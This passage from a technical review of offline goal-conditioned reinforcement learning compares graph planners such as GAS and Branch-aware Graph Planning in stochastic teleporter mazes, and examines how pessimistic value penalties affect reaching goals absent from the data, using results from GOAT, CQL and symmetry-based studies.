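GAS adds an edge between two clusters if the learned distance between them is short, even if no recording moves from one to the other. This lets it join recordings that pass close to each other without sharing an exact state, but it can also add false shortcuts where the learned distance is too short. The AntMaze results suggest that such shortcuts were rare there, perhaps because an embedding built around distances is less likely than a plain network to underestimate the distance between states on opposite sides of a wall.

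### When luck looks like a route

Graph search assumes that the agent can reliably travel each edge. In a deterministic environment, a single recording is enough to justify this assumption. *PathBridger* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) uses recorded segments as limits on the true distance, and states that these limits depend on deterministic dynamics. In a stochastic environment, a recording may show a lucky trip that the agent can't reliably repeat.

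Suppose a black hole sends the agent to one of three exits with equal probability, and only the first exit leads to the goal. Hindsight relabeling assigns each trip a goal that it reached, so this goal is paired only with trips that came out at the first exit. The relabeled data for this goal therefore contain only successes, and entering the black hole looks certain to work when it actually works a third of the time. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that hindsight relabeling can overestimate an action in this way but is unbiased in deterministic environments. *USHER* (2022) corrects the bias by reweighting the relabeled examples, which raised success in a range of random environments.

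Random goals bring the failures back into training, since they also pair the goal with the other two exits, but GCIVL's expectile gives the successes extra weight. Ignoring the steps along the way, the black hole appears to work 82% of the time at τ = 0.9. GAS uses τ = 0.999 for AntMaze. At that setting, the black hole would appear to work 99.8% of the time, and even an action that succeeds once in 100 tries would appear 91% reliable.

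GAS is also weak here because its distance is the same in both directions. The agent can pass from a black hole to a dead end in one step but can't come back. If the embedding places the two close together, the dead end seems to have a short way out.

### Branch-aware graph planning

Bae and colleagues designed Branch-aware Graph Planning (BGP) to avoid routes that depend on luck. BGP changes both the nodes and the edges of the graph.

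BGP places its nodes, called landmarks, where the future is hard to predict. A neural network predicts the next five actions and states as normal distributions, and BGP adds up the uncertainty of the five predictions. It clusters the most uncertain states, between 1% and 50% of the data depending on the maze, and uses the recorded state nearest to each cluster's centre as a landmark. It assigns every other state to the cluster with the nearest centre. The total includes uncertainty about which action comes next, so an ordinary junction where recordings go different ways can also become a landmark.

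The cost of an edge depends on the goal. For an edge from landmark i to landmark j, it is

e(i,j) = average of max(0, d(s′,g) − d(s,g)),

where s is a state in the cluster of i, and s′ is a state in any cluster that the recordings go on to reach from j. The cost therefore measures how much further from the goal the agent may end up after passing through j.

Suppose the agent is 20 steps from the goal and j is the entrance to a black hole, with exits 5, 8 and 40 steps from the goal. On average an exit is about 18 steps away, so the gamble looks slightly favourable. But the formula counts the two lucky exits as 0 and the unlucky one as 20, which gives a cost of 6.7. Good luck can't make up for bad luck. If the third exit is a dead end, its distance is infinite, so the cost is infinite too and BGP removes the edge. (Bae and colleagues also describe negative costs for edges that bring the agent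 closer, which the printed formula can't produce. Infinite distances remove an edge in either case.)

The distances d must be accurate for this to work, so BGP first builds a simpler graph on the same landmarks, with edge lengths of −V. It sets d to the length of the shortest path in that graph, or to infinity if there is no path. BGP also trains V and HIQL's two policies on short windows of each trajectory, using only goals from the same window. As a side effect, training no longer includes the distant random goals that produced the error in the four-state example.

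### How much of the improvement comes from the edges?

In OGBench's teleport mazes, which have two black holes, a planner with ordinary edge lengths preferred routes through them and succeeded about 33% of the time. Bae and colleagues then removed or replaced one part of BGP at a time and averaged the results over the navigate and stitch data of the AntMaze with teleporters:

| Version | Success |
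|---|---|
| Full method | 91% |
| Uncertainty over one step instead of five | 87% |
| Training on whole trajectories | 84% |
| Random landmarks | 69% |
| d taken directly from long-range values | 47% |
| Ordinary edge lengths | 44% |

HIQL without any graph averages 39% on these two datasets, so a graph with ordinary edges improved on it only slightly.

The version that scored 47% is the most direct test of whether planning can replace distant values. It has the same landmarks and cost formula as the full method, but it uses −V(s,g) as the distance to the goal instead of adding up short distances, and it scored 44 points lower. Inaccurate distant values are one likely reason. Another is that −V is always finite. With γ = 0.99, its correct value for a dead end is 100, so a dead end can raise an edge's cost but can't remove the edge.

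Bae and colleagues also varied the number of black holes from zero to four. On navigate data, HIQL often succeeded without black holes but much less often as more were added, while BGP's success rate hardly declined. On stitch data, HIQL failed without black holes but succeeded about a third of the time with them, because a lucky jump took it to goals it couldn't otherwise reach. A success rate can therefore rise through luck without any improvement in the agent's planning.

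In the main comparison, GAS matches BGP in some mazes without teleporters but falls far behind in those with them:

| Dataset | HIQL | GAS | BGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze large, explore | 4% | 94% | 97% |
| AntMaze giant, navigate | 65% | 78% | 88% |
| AntMaze giant, stitch | 2% | 88% | 88% |
| AntMaze teleport, navigate | 42% | 39% | 90% |
| AntMaze teleport, stitch | 36% | 39% | 92% |
| AntMaze teleport, explore | 34% | 32% | 93% |
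| PointMaze giant, stitch | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| PointMaze teleport, stitch | 34% | 6% | 98% |

The AntMaze rows fit the idea that short-range distances are enough for long deterministic routes but not for routes with random outcomes. In the teleport mazes, GAS does no better than HIQL despite its graph. The PointMaze rows are harder to interpret. A point is easier to steer than an ant, yet GAS scores 0% in the giant maze. Baek and colleagues didn't test PointMaze, so this may reflect unsuitable settings more than a flaw in the method.

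Other methods outperform BGP on some tasks. In the scene task with the robot arm, BGP scores 60%, compared with 74% for GAS in the experiments of Baek and colleagues. On the stitch data for the giant HumanoidMaze, it scores 69%, compared with 80% for LAVL, which improves the value function itself and uses no graph.

The published BGP scores also use the best settings found for each dataset. On the navigate data of the AntMaze with teleporters, Bae and colleagues estimated how well a user would do with a limited search over 60 settings. The expected success rate was 65% when only one setting was tested, with a 95% interval from 12% to 88%, and it reached 80% after 35 test episodes. The best earlier method in their comparison scored 53%, which is below the expected 65%, but a user who chose poor settings could do worse than that method. An offline user may have no safe way to run the test episodes.

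### Attaching a goal that nobody recorded

A graph planner can't choose an impossible waypoint such as X, as an agent that generates its own targets might, because every node in its graph is a recorded state. But if the user's goal isn't in the dataset, the planner has to connect it to the graph using a learned distance, which is a guess about an unseen goal.

In the maze, this can work well. If the network has learned that neighbouring cells are usually one step apart, it will join R to Q. It may also join cell 3 to P, although no recording contains that step, which lets the planner find the real route from 0 to R. A penalty on unconnected pairs would tend to stop the planner from finding this route. But the same generalization also joins X to cell 2, so the planner sends the robot there and the robot pushes against the wall, just as it did with straight-line values.

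Requiring recorded moves between clusters would keep out many false edges. In tasks where BGP clusters states by a learned embedding, it keeps an edge only if the transition appears at least 20 times in the recordings. That rule would also remove the step from 3 to P. BGP also can't account for unlucky outcomes that are missing from the data. If no recorded trip through a black hole ended in the dead end, the edge cost doesn't reflect that exit.

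The final link to the goal matters most when the dataset contains few of the possible goals, as in OGBench's largest button puzzle. Neither Baek and colleagues nor Bae and colleagues report results on the button puzzles.

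## How many reachable goals does pessimism give up?

A penalty on unsupported values can stop the robot from heading for the walled-in cell X, but it may also keep the robot from reaching R, an unrecorded cell that it could reach without the penalty. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured how well offline agents reach goals outside their data. It concluded that pessimism hinders this generalization and that advantage-weighted imitation generalizes better. The experiments support the claim about imitation better than the claim about pessimism.

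### Training on half a circle

The simplest test uses a point on an open plane that moves at most one unit per step in each dimension. The best policy is always to head for the goal, so an agent that learns this rule can reach any goal. The training trajectories lead mainly to goals on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The test goals lie all around that circle and a larger one of radius 20.

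Each cell in the table gives the success rate on the inner circle, then the rate on the outer circle. DDPG trains a policy to choose the action with the highest Q and has no protection against overestimation. CQL is the same agent with the conservative Q-learning penalty added. Both use hindsight relabeling.

| Method | 10 expert recordings | 10 noisy recordings | 50 noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
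| WGCSL | 82% / 40% | 94% / 53% | 96% / 81% |
| GCSL | 72% / 3% | 66% / 12% | 98% / 33% |
| CQL | 39% / 1% | 52% / 16% | 84% / 75% |
| DDPG | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 60% / 16% |

With ten expert recordings, CQL's paths stayed in the upper half of the plane. Its 39% success rate is about what an agent would get if it reached most of the upper goals and none of the lower ones. Changing the strength of the penalty didn't help much. Across five settings, CQL never exceeded 45% on the inner circle or 9% on the outer one.

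But CQL did leave the upper half when it had more varied data. With 50 noisy recordings, it reached 84% of the goals on the inner circle. If the goals are spread evenly, it must have reached at least two thirds of those on the lower half. Here, success on the outer circle was highest with a medium penalty, at 75%, compared with 46% with the weakest penalty and 21% with the strongest.

### Familiar and unseen goals in 26 tasks

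The main benchmark has nine groups of tasks with a simulated robot arm or hand. In one group, the arm pushes a box across a table, and Yang and colleagues kept only recordings in which the box stays on the right. In the familiar task, the box starts and ends on the right. In three other tasks, the start, the goal or both are on the left. Across the nine groups, 9 tasks are familiar and 17 are not. Each result covers 200 random goals and five training runs.

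| Method | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 90% | 68% | 25% |
| WGCSL | 88% | 62% | 30% |
| CQL | 69% | 47% | 32% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 89% | 60% | 33% |
| DDPG | 45% | 24% | 47% |
| GoFAR | 83% | 41% | 51% |
| GCSL | 62% | 29% | 54% |

Yang and colleagues propose GOAT (Generalizable Offline goAl-condiTioned RL). The version in the table leaves out an optional change to its value loss.

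In four of the 17 "unseen" tasks, the goal is inside the region the data cover and only the starting position is new. The other 13 tasks have goals outside the recorded region or range. WGCSL averages 60% on those 13 and CQL 46%, so excluding the four hardly changes the comparison.

### GOAT: optimism about goals, pessimism about actions

Yang and colleagues based GOAT on a bound from the theory of domain generalization, which studies how a model trained on one distribution performs on another. Suppose an expert policy does well on both the training and the test goals. With probability 1 − δ, the return that a learned policy loses relative to this expert is at most

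2R/(1 − γ)² · (I + E + D + √((log 2|Π| + log 1/δ)/(2m))).

- R is the largest reward for one step.
- I is the imitation error, the difference between the learned policy and the weighted recorded behaviour that it imitates.
- E is the difference between that weighted behaviour and the true expert.
- D is the distribution shift, which measures how much the training and test pairs of state and goal differ. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that don't overlap.
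- The last term shrinks as the number of samples m grows. |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from.

The bound suggests what to improve, but it is too loose to predict success on unseen goals. The experiments use a reward of 1 and γ = 0.98, so the factor in front is 5,000. If the training and test pairs don't overlap, D is 2 and the bound exceeds 10,000. The highest possible return is 50, so no policy can lose more than that.

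Advantage weights reduce E by favouring the better recorded actions, and hindsight relabeling increases m. GOAT's new element is meant to reduce D. A second theorem states that uniform training weights minimise the worst-case shift when the test distribution is unknown but cannot concentrate too heavily on a few pairs. Suppose four pairs make up 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the training data, and a test may put up to half its weight on any one of them. The worst test puts half its weight on each of two rare pairs, which gives a D of 1.6. With equal training weights, the worst-case D is 1.0.

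GOAT approximates equal weights by giving more weight to rare pairs. It trains five Q networks and uses the standard deviation of their estimates as a sign of rarity, since networks tend to disagree where data are scarce. After scaling this number to a value x between 0 and 1, it multiplies each example's imitation weight by

u = min(1, tanh(wx) + 0.5),

where w is a setting between 1 and 2.5. The weight runs from 0.5 to 1, so a rare goal counts at most twice as much as a common one. In practice, GOAT gives more weight to distant goals and to examples that the policy imitates badly.

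A pessimistic method would use the same disagreement to lower the value. Yang and colleagues describe their approach, GOAT, as optimistic about which goals to train on and pessimistic about which actions to choose. The optimism is fairly safe because the goals come from hindsight relabeling. GOAT can therefore give more weight to rare successes without assuming that unconnected goals are reachable.

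However, reweighting can't add goals that are missing from the data. Their weight stays at zero however large the multiplier, so reweighting can't produce the uniform distribution in the theorem if a whole region of goals is missing. GOAT reaches such goals only if the network generalizes from recorded ones.

Yang and colleagues also added GOAT's components one at a time and measured the average success on the 17 unseen tasks:

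| Components | Success |
|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 22% |
| + hindsight relabeling | 29% |
| + advantage weights | 53% |
| + a much lower weight for actions with low advantage | 62% |
| + five Q networks | 63% |
| + higher weight for rare goals | 68% |
| + lower expectile in the value loss | 71% |

The largest gain comes from advantage weights, which depend on a learned value function. The weight for rare goals adds 4.5 points. Restoring WGCSL's original discount weight lowered success on unseen tasks from 62.1% to 59.5% but hardly changed success on familiar ones.

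### Did pessimism cause the loss?

CQL trails WGCSL by 16 points on unseen tasks, but it trails by 19 points on familiar ones. When the goals change, it loses about the same share of its success as WGCSL and a much smaller share than GoFAR. Most of its deficit therefore has little to do with unseen goals. CQL scores only 20% on one familiar sliding task and 2% on the familiar hand task, so its scores there have little room to fall.

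Leaving out the sliding and hand tasks gives a fairer comparison. Averaged over the other six groups, CQL falls from 92% on familiar tasks to 68% on unseen ones, and WGCSL from 97% to 77%. The gap between them roughly doubles, so pessimism may indeed lower success on unseen tasks. The difference is clearest when the arm lifts an object. Both methods almost always succeed at the low heights in the data, but at greater heights CQL succeeds 45% of the time and WGCSL 67%.

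Still, WGCSL and CQL differ in much more than pessimism, since WGCSL imitates recorded actions while CQL maximises Q. Comparing CQL with DDPG, which is the same agent without the penalty, isolates the penalty's effect. Adding the penalty raised success by 24 points on familiar tasks and by 23 points on unseen ones. DDPG overestimates the value of unrecorded actions so badly that correcting this helps with both kinds of goal.

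Too much pessimism can nevertheless hurt. MSG, another method in the benchmark, trains five Q networks and chooses actions by their average minus c times their standard deviation. Yang and colleagues tried four values of c:

| c | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.4% | 42.4% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 43.1% |
| 7 | 69.9% | 39.4% |

Increasing pessimism up to c = 5 improved success on both familiar and unseen tasks. Raising c from 5 to 7 increased success on familiar tasks by 1.4 points but lowered it on unseen ones by 3.7. This is the study's most direct evidence that pessimism can give up reachable goals, but the drop is small and appears at only one setting. An engineer who tunes c on familiar goals would still choose 7 and get worse results on unseen ones.

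More pessimism doesn't always lower success on unseen tasks. GOAT's last component uses an expectile below 0.5, which makes value estimates more pessimistic by giving more weight to the low end of the targets. This raised success on unseen tasks by three points for both GOAT and WGCSL, although adding CQL's penalty to WGCSL didn't help. Yang and colleagues suspect that a low expectile ranks the advantages more accurately.

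Choices unrelated to pessimism can affect success on unseen tasks as much as pessimism does. When Yang and colleagues replaced GOAT's Q networks with V networks, success fell from 68% to 51% on unseen tasks but by less than three points on familiar ones. GoFAR's large loss probably has another cause, its lack of hindsight relabeling. Adding relabeling considerably improved its results on unseen tasks.

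CQL, moreover, penalizes actions. CGCIVL's penalty on random goals is a more obvious threat to unrecorded goals, and this study predates it.

### Pessimism in the wrong places

The strength of a penalty may matter less than where it is applied. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) studied this in *Generalization in offline RL* using symmetries, which are changes to a situation that leave the correct values the same. In their main example, an arm with a shoulder and an elbow must bring its hand to the centre of a circle. The shoulder sits on the circle, and rotating the whole scene doesn't change the correct value of each action. The agent trains with the shoulder in four positions, 90° apart, and is tested at other angles.

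To separate the effects of pessimism from its causes, they choose a set of pessimistic values and train a network to copy them. The amount of pessimism, η, is the largest difference between a correct value and its pessimistic version. Their main theorem concerns an infinitely wide network and makes two assumptions:

1. The pessimistic values respect the symmetry, so they are the same at all four training positions.
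2. In every training state, the best action's value exceeds those of all worse actions by a margin above some threshold.

Then, with high probability, the agent acts optimally at every test angle, however large η is. The proof bounds how much the network's output can change between a training angle and a test angle. If the margin is more than twice that bound, the order of the actions can't flip.

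One step in the proof is doubtful. To make the threshold independent of η, Weltevrede and colleagues assume that the pessimistic values are no larger in magnitude than the correct ones. This assumption fails if a strong penalty makes the values large and negative, so the printed proof doesn't cover unlimited pessimism.

A second theorem shows that weaker pessimism can generalize worse if it breaks the symmetry. In the example behind it, the agent starts somewhere on a circle and has three actions. Action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 1. Actions 2 and 3 do nothing, so with γ = 0.99 they are worth 0.99 each. Suppose the training values are at most 0.1 too low, but in different places for different actions:

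| Start | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 90° | 1 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 180° | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 45° (not in training) | 1 | 0.94 | 1.01 |

Action 1 is best at all four training positions, and no training value is too high. But lowering some values has created an overestimate between them. A smooth curve through action 3's four values peaks at about 1.01, halfway between 0° and 90°. At that position, the agent prefers action 3, stays where it is and never collects the reward.

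If the penalty instead lowers the values of actions 2 and 3 by 10 at all four positions, the curve is flat and action 1 ranks highest at every position. This calculation ignores the network's errors. The theorem requires a larger η to guarantee a failure despite them, but still far less pessimism than in the symmetric case.

Weltevrede and colleagues then tested ordinary networks on the arm. The table gives the average return at new angles over 50 training runs, where a perfect agent scores about 1:

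| η | Symmetric pessimism | Asymmetric pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Mild asymmetric pessimism did worse than symmetric pessimism that was a hundred times as strong. The agent that dropped to 0.23 also scored only 0.51 at the training angles, so part of its drop has a different cause.

The symmetric column makes pessimism look better than it would be in practice. Weltevrede and colleagues subtracted η from every action except the best one, so a larger η also made the best action easier to recognize. An offline agent can't exempt the best action because it doesn't know which one that is. The experiment shows that strong pessimism need not prevent generalization, but a penalty that an offline agent could apply may not help in the same way.

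In offline learning, the recordings determine which values the penalty lowers most. In the maze, walking from cell 3 to cell 4 takes as long as walking back, so V(3,4) and V(4,3) should be equal. But the recordings contain only the walk from cell 3 to cell 4, so a penalty on random goals lowers V(4,3) much more than V(3,4).

One remedy is to impose the symmetry directly. Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on ten recordings from a single shoulder position and compared two ways of using 90° rotations. The first adds rotated copies to the training data. The second adds a consistency loss, which penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the original and the rotated observation. They applied these to the policy in implicit Q-learning and to the value function in CQL:

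| Agent and recordings | No rotations | Rotated copies | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Implicit Q-learning, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Implicit Q-learning, poor | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, poor | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Adding rotated copies and adding the consistency loss each helped both agents, but the consistency loss was clearly better mainly with implicit Q-learning. Applying either one only to implicit Q-learning's value function made almost no difference, because the separate policy network was never trained on the rotated observations.

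The designer has to know the symmetry beforehand, and assuming a wrong one does harm. Treating travel times as equal in both directions is right for the maze but wrong for a robot that can break an object it can't repair. The experiments also cover only one environment, where the goal never changes and the test angles are new but lie on the same circle as the training positions. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides theory for the related problem of acting in new environments. Weltevrede and colleagues cite it as further support for the view that pessimism can help generalization.

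### When does pessimism pay?

Suppose an agent can either pursue a goal or decline it, and pursues only goals with a high enough value. It can then make two kinds of mistake:

| | Value raised: the agent tries | Value lowered: the agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable goal | No loss | L, the cost of a lost goal |
| Unreachable goal | W, the cost of a futile trip | No loss |

If a share p of such goals is reachable, trying costs (1 − p)W on average and declining costs pL. Pessimism pays when

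p < W/(W + L).

If attempting an unreachable goal is as bad as declining a reachable one, the agent should decline only when fewer than half of these goals are reachable. If a failed attempt can damage the robot and is nine times as bad as declining a reachable goal, the agent should decline whenever fewer than 90% are reachable.

In the maze, the three recordings leave 100 pairs of visited cells unconnected, and the robot can make all of those trips. Adding R and X as goals from each of the 13 visited cells gives another 13 reachable pairs and 13 unreachable ones. The robot can therefore reach the goal in 113 of the 126 pairs. If all pairs are equally likely, p is about 90%, and blanket pessimism is worthwhile only if a futile trip is at least 8.7 times as bad as giving up a reachable goal.

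The study by Yang and colleagues covers only the top row of the table. Their theory assumes an expert that does well on the test goals, which rules out impossible ones. The benchmark counts only successes, so every method would score zero on an impossible goal, even if it recognised the goal as impossible. The results therefore can't show how many futile attempts pessimism prevents.

Pessimism can still raise success when every test goal is reachable, because it can prevent an inflated value from making the agent fail on a trip recorded in the data, as in the four-state example. This would explain why CGCIVL did badly without its penalty on a benchmark with no impossible goals. W should therefore include any reachable goals that the agent misses because of overestimation.

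Wrongly rejecting a final goal also does more harm than wrongly rejecting a waypoint. Suppose 8% of an agent's candidates are impossible, roughly the share that Zhao reported for Skipper, and each futile trip wastes 100 steps. Trusting a candidate then wastes 8 steps on average. Rejecting a good waypoint may waste only two steps if the agent can use another one nearby, so rejecting a candidate waypoint wastes about 1.8 steps on average. The user's final goal has no substitute. If losing a reachable goal counts as 100 wasted steps, rejecting the final goal wastes 92 steps on average, while trusting it still wastes 8. An agent can therefore be stricter about its own waypoints than about the user's goals. It must still reject waypoints selectively, because lowering every waypoint's value by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged.

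This table assumes that the agent can decline a goal. In benchmarks it always has to act, so a low value for the user's goal is useful only if it changes which action or waypoint the agent chooses.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, analysed a simpler version of the choice, in which a learner must pick one of several options using a fixed record of their rewards. It scores each option by its average reward plus α/√n, where n is the number of times the option appears. The rule is pessimistic if α is negative, neutral if it is zero and optimistic if it is positive. They prove that all three kinds of rule have nearly the best possible worst-case loss, provided that α isn't too large in either direction.

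Suppose one option averages 0.6 over 100 trials and another scores 0.7 in a single trial. With a pessimistic α = −1, their scores are 0.5 and −0.3, so the learner picks the first. With an optimistic α = 1, they are 0.7 and 1.7, so it picks the second. Pessimism does well if the record contains many trials of a good option, while optimism does well if it contains many trials of the bad options, because the learner can then rule them out.

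Xiao and colleagues give a reason to prefer pessimism when nothing else is known. If a random five of ten options have plenty of data, pessimism has the better theoretical guarantee in at least 99.6% of cases, because those five will usually include a good option. A trip with no recorded route is different because the record contains no good option. Pessimism suits trips that the recordings cover well, but it may make the agent give up reachable goals that the recordings miss.

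### Later tests

OGBench does not measure how many reachable goals pessimism gives up, because Park and colleagues aim only at reaching states in the dataset. Most configurations of its largest button puzzle are unrecorded, but an average success rate combines goals inside and outside the data. CGCIVL's published scores therefore don't show how many unrecorded goals the agent gives up because of its penalty. A direct test would remove a reachable region from the data, add some impossible goals, and count successes and futile trips as η increases.

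*Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations* (Modhe, Gao and colleagues, 2023) suggests a compromise for agents without goals. The method keeps a conservative penalty but also trains on imagined states a little outside the data. It creates them by shifting recorded states in directions that raise or lower the estimated value, then measures how much several learned models of the environment disagree about the result. It keeps only states whose disagreement falls within the middle half of the range for recorded states, since less disagreement suggests that a state adds little and more suggests that the models are unreliable there. This improved performance on several tasks and lowered the average Q on the recorded data. Because the imagined states stay close to the data, the method could help with R but not with a goal in a distant, unrecorded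 region.

The other compromise is to postpone choosing how pessimistic to be until the agent can practise. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes four policies trained offline with different balances between predicted reward and uncertainty. After further practice, the most optimistic policy did best on a task with changed rewards and dynamics, while the most pessimistic did best on the original task. The same reversal occurred in four controlled settings. The proposed method therefore keeps a pool of policies and learns during practice which one to use in each state.

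Yang and colleagues also let their agents practise, starting with policies trained on one side of the table and adding goals on the other side. GOAT learned to reach the new goals fastest, while the agent that started from CQL improved slowly. An agent that must stay offline can't test whether it is too pessimistic, so its designer has to decide in advance how pessimistic to make it.
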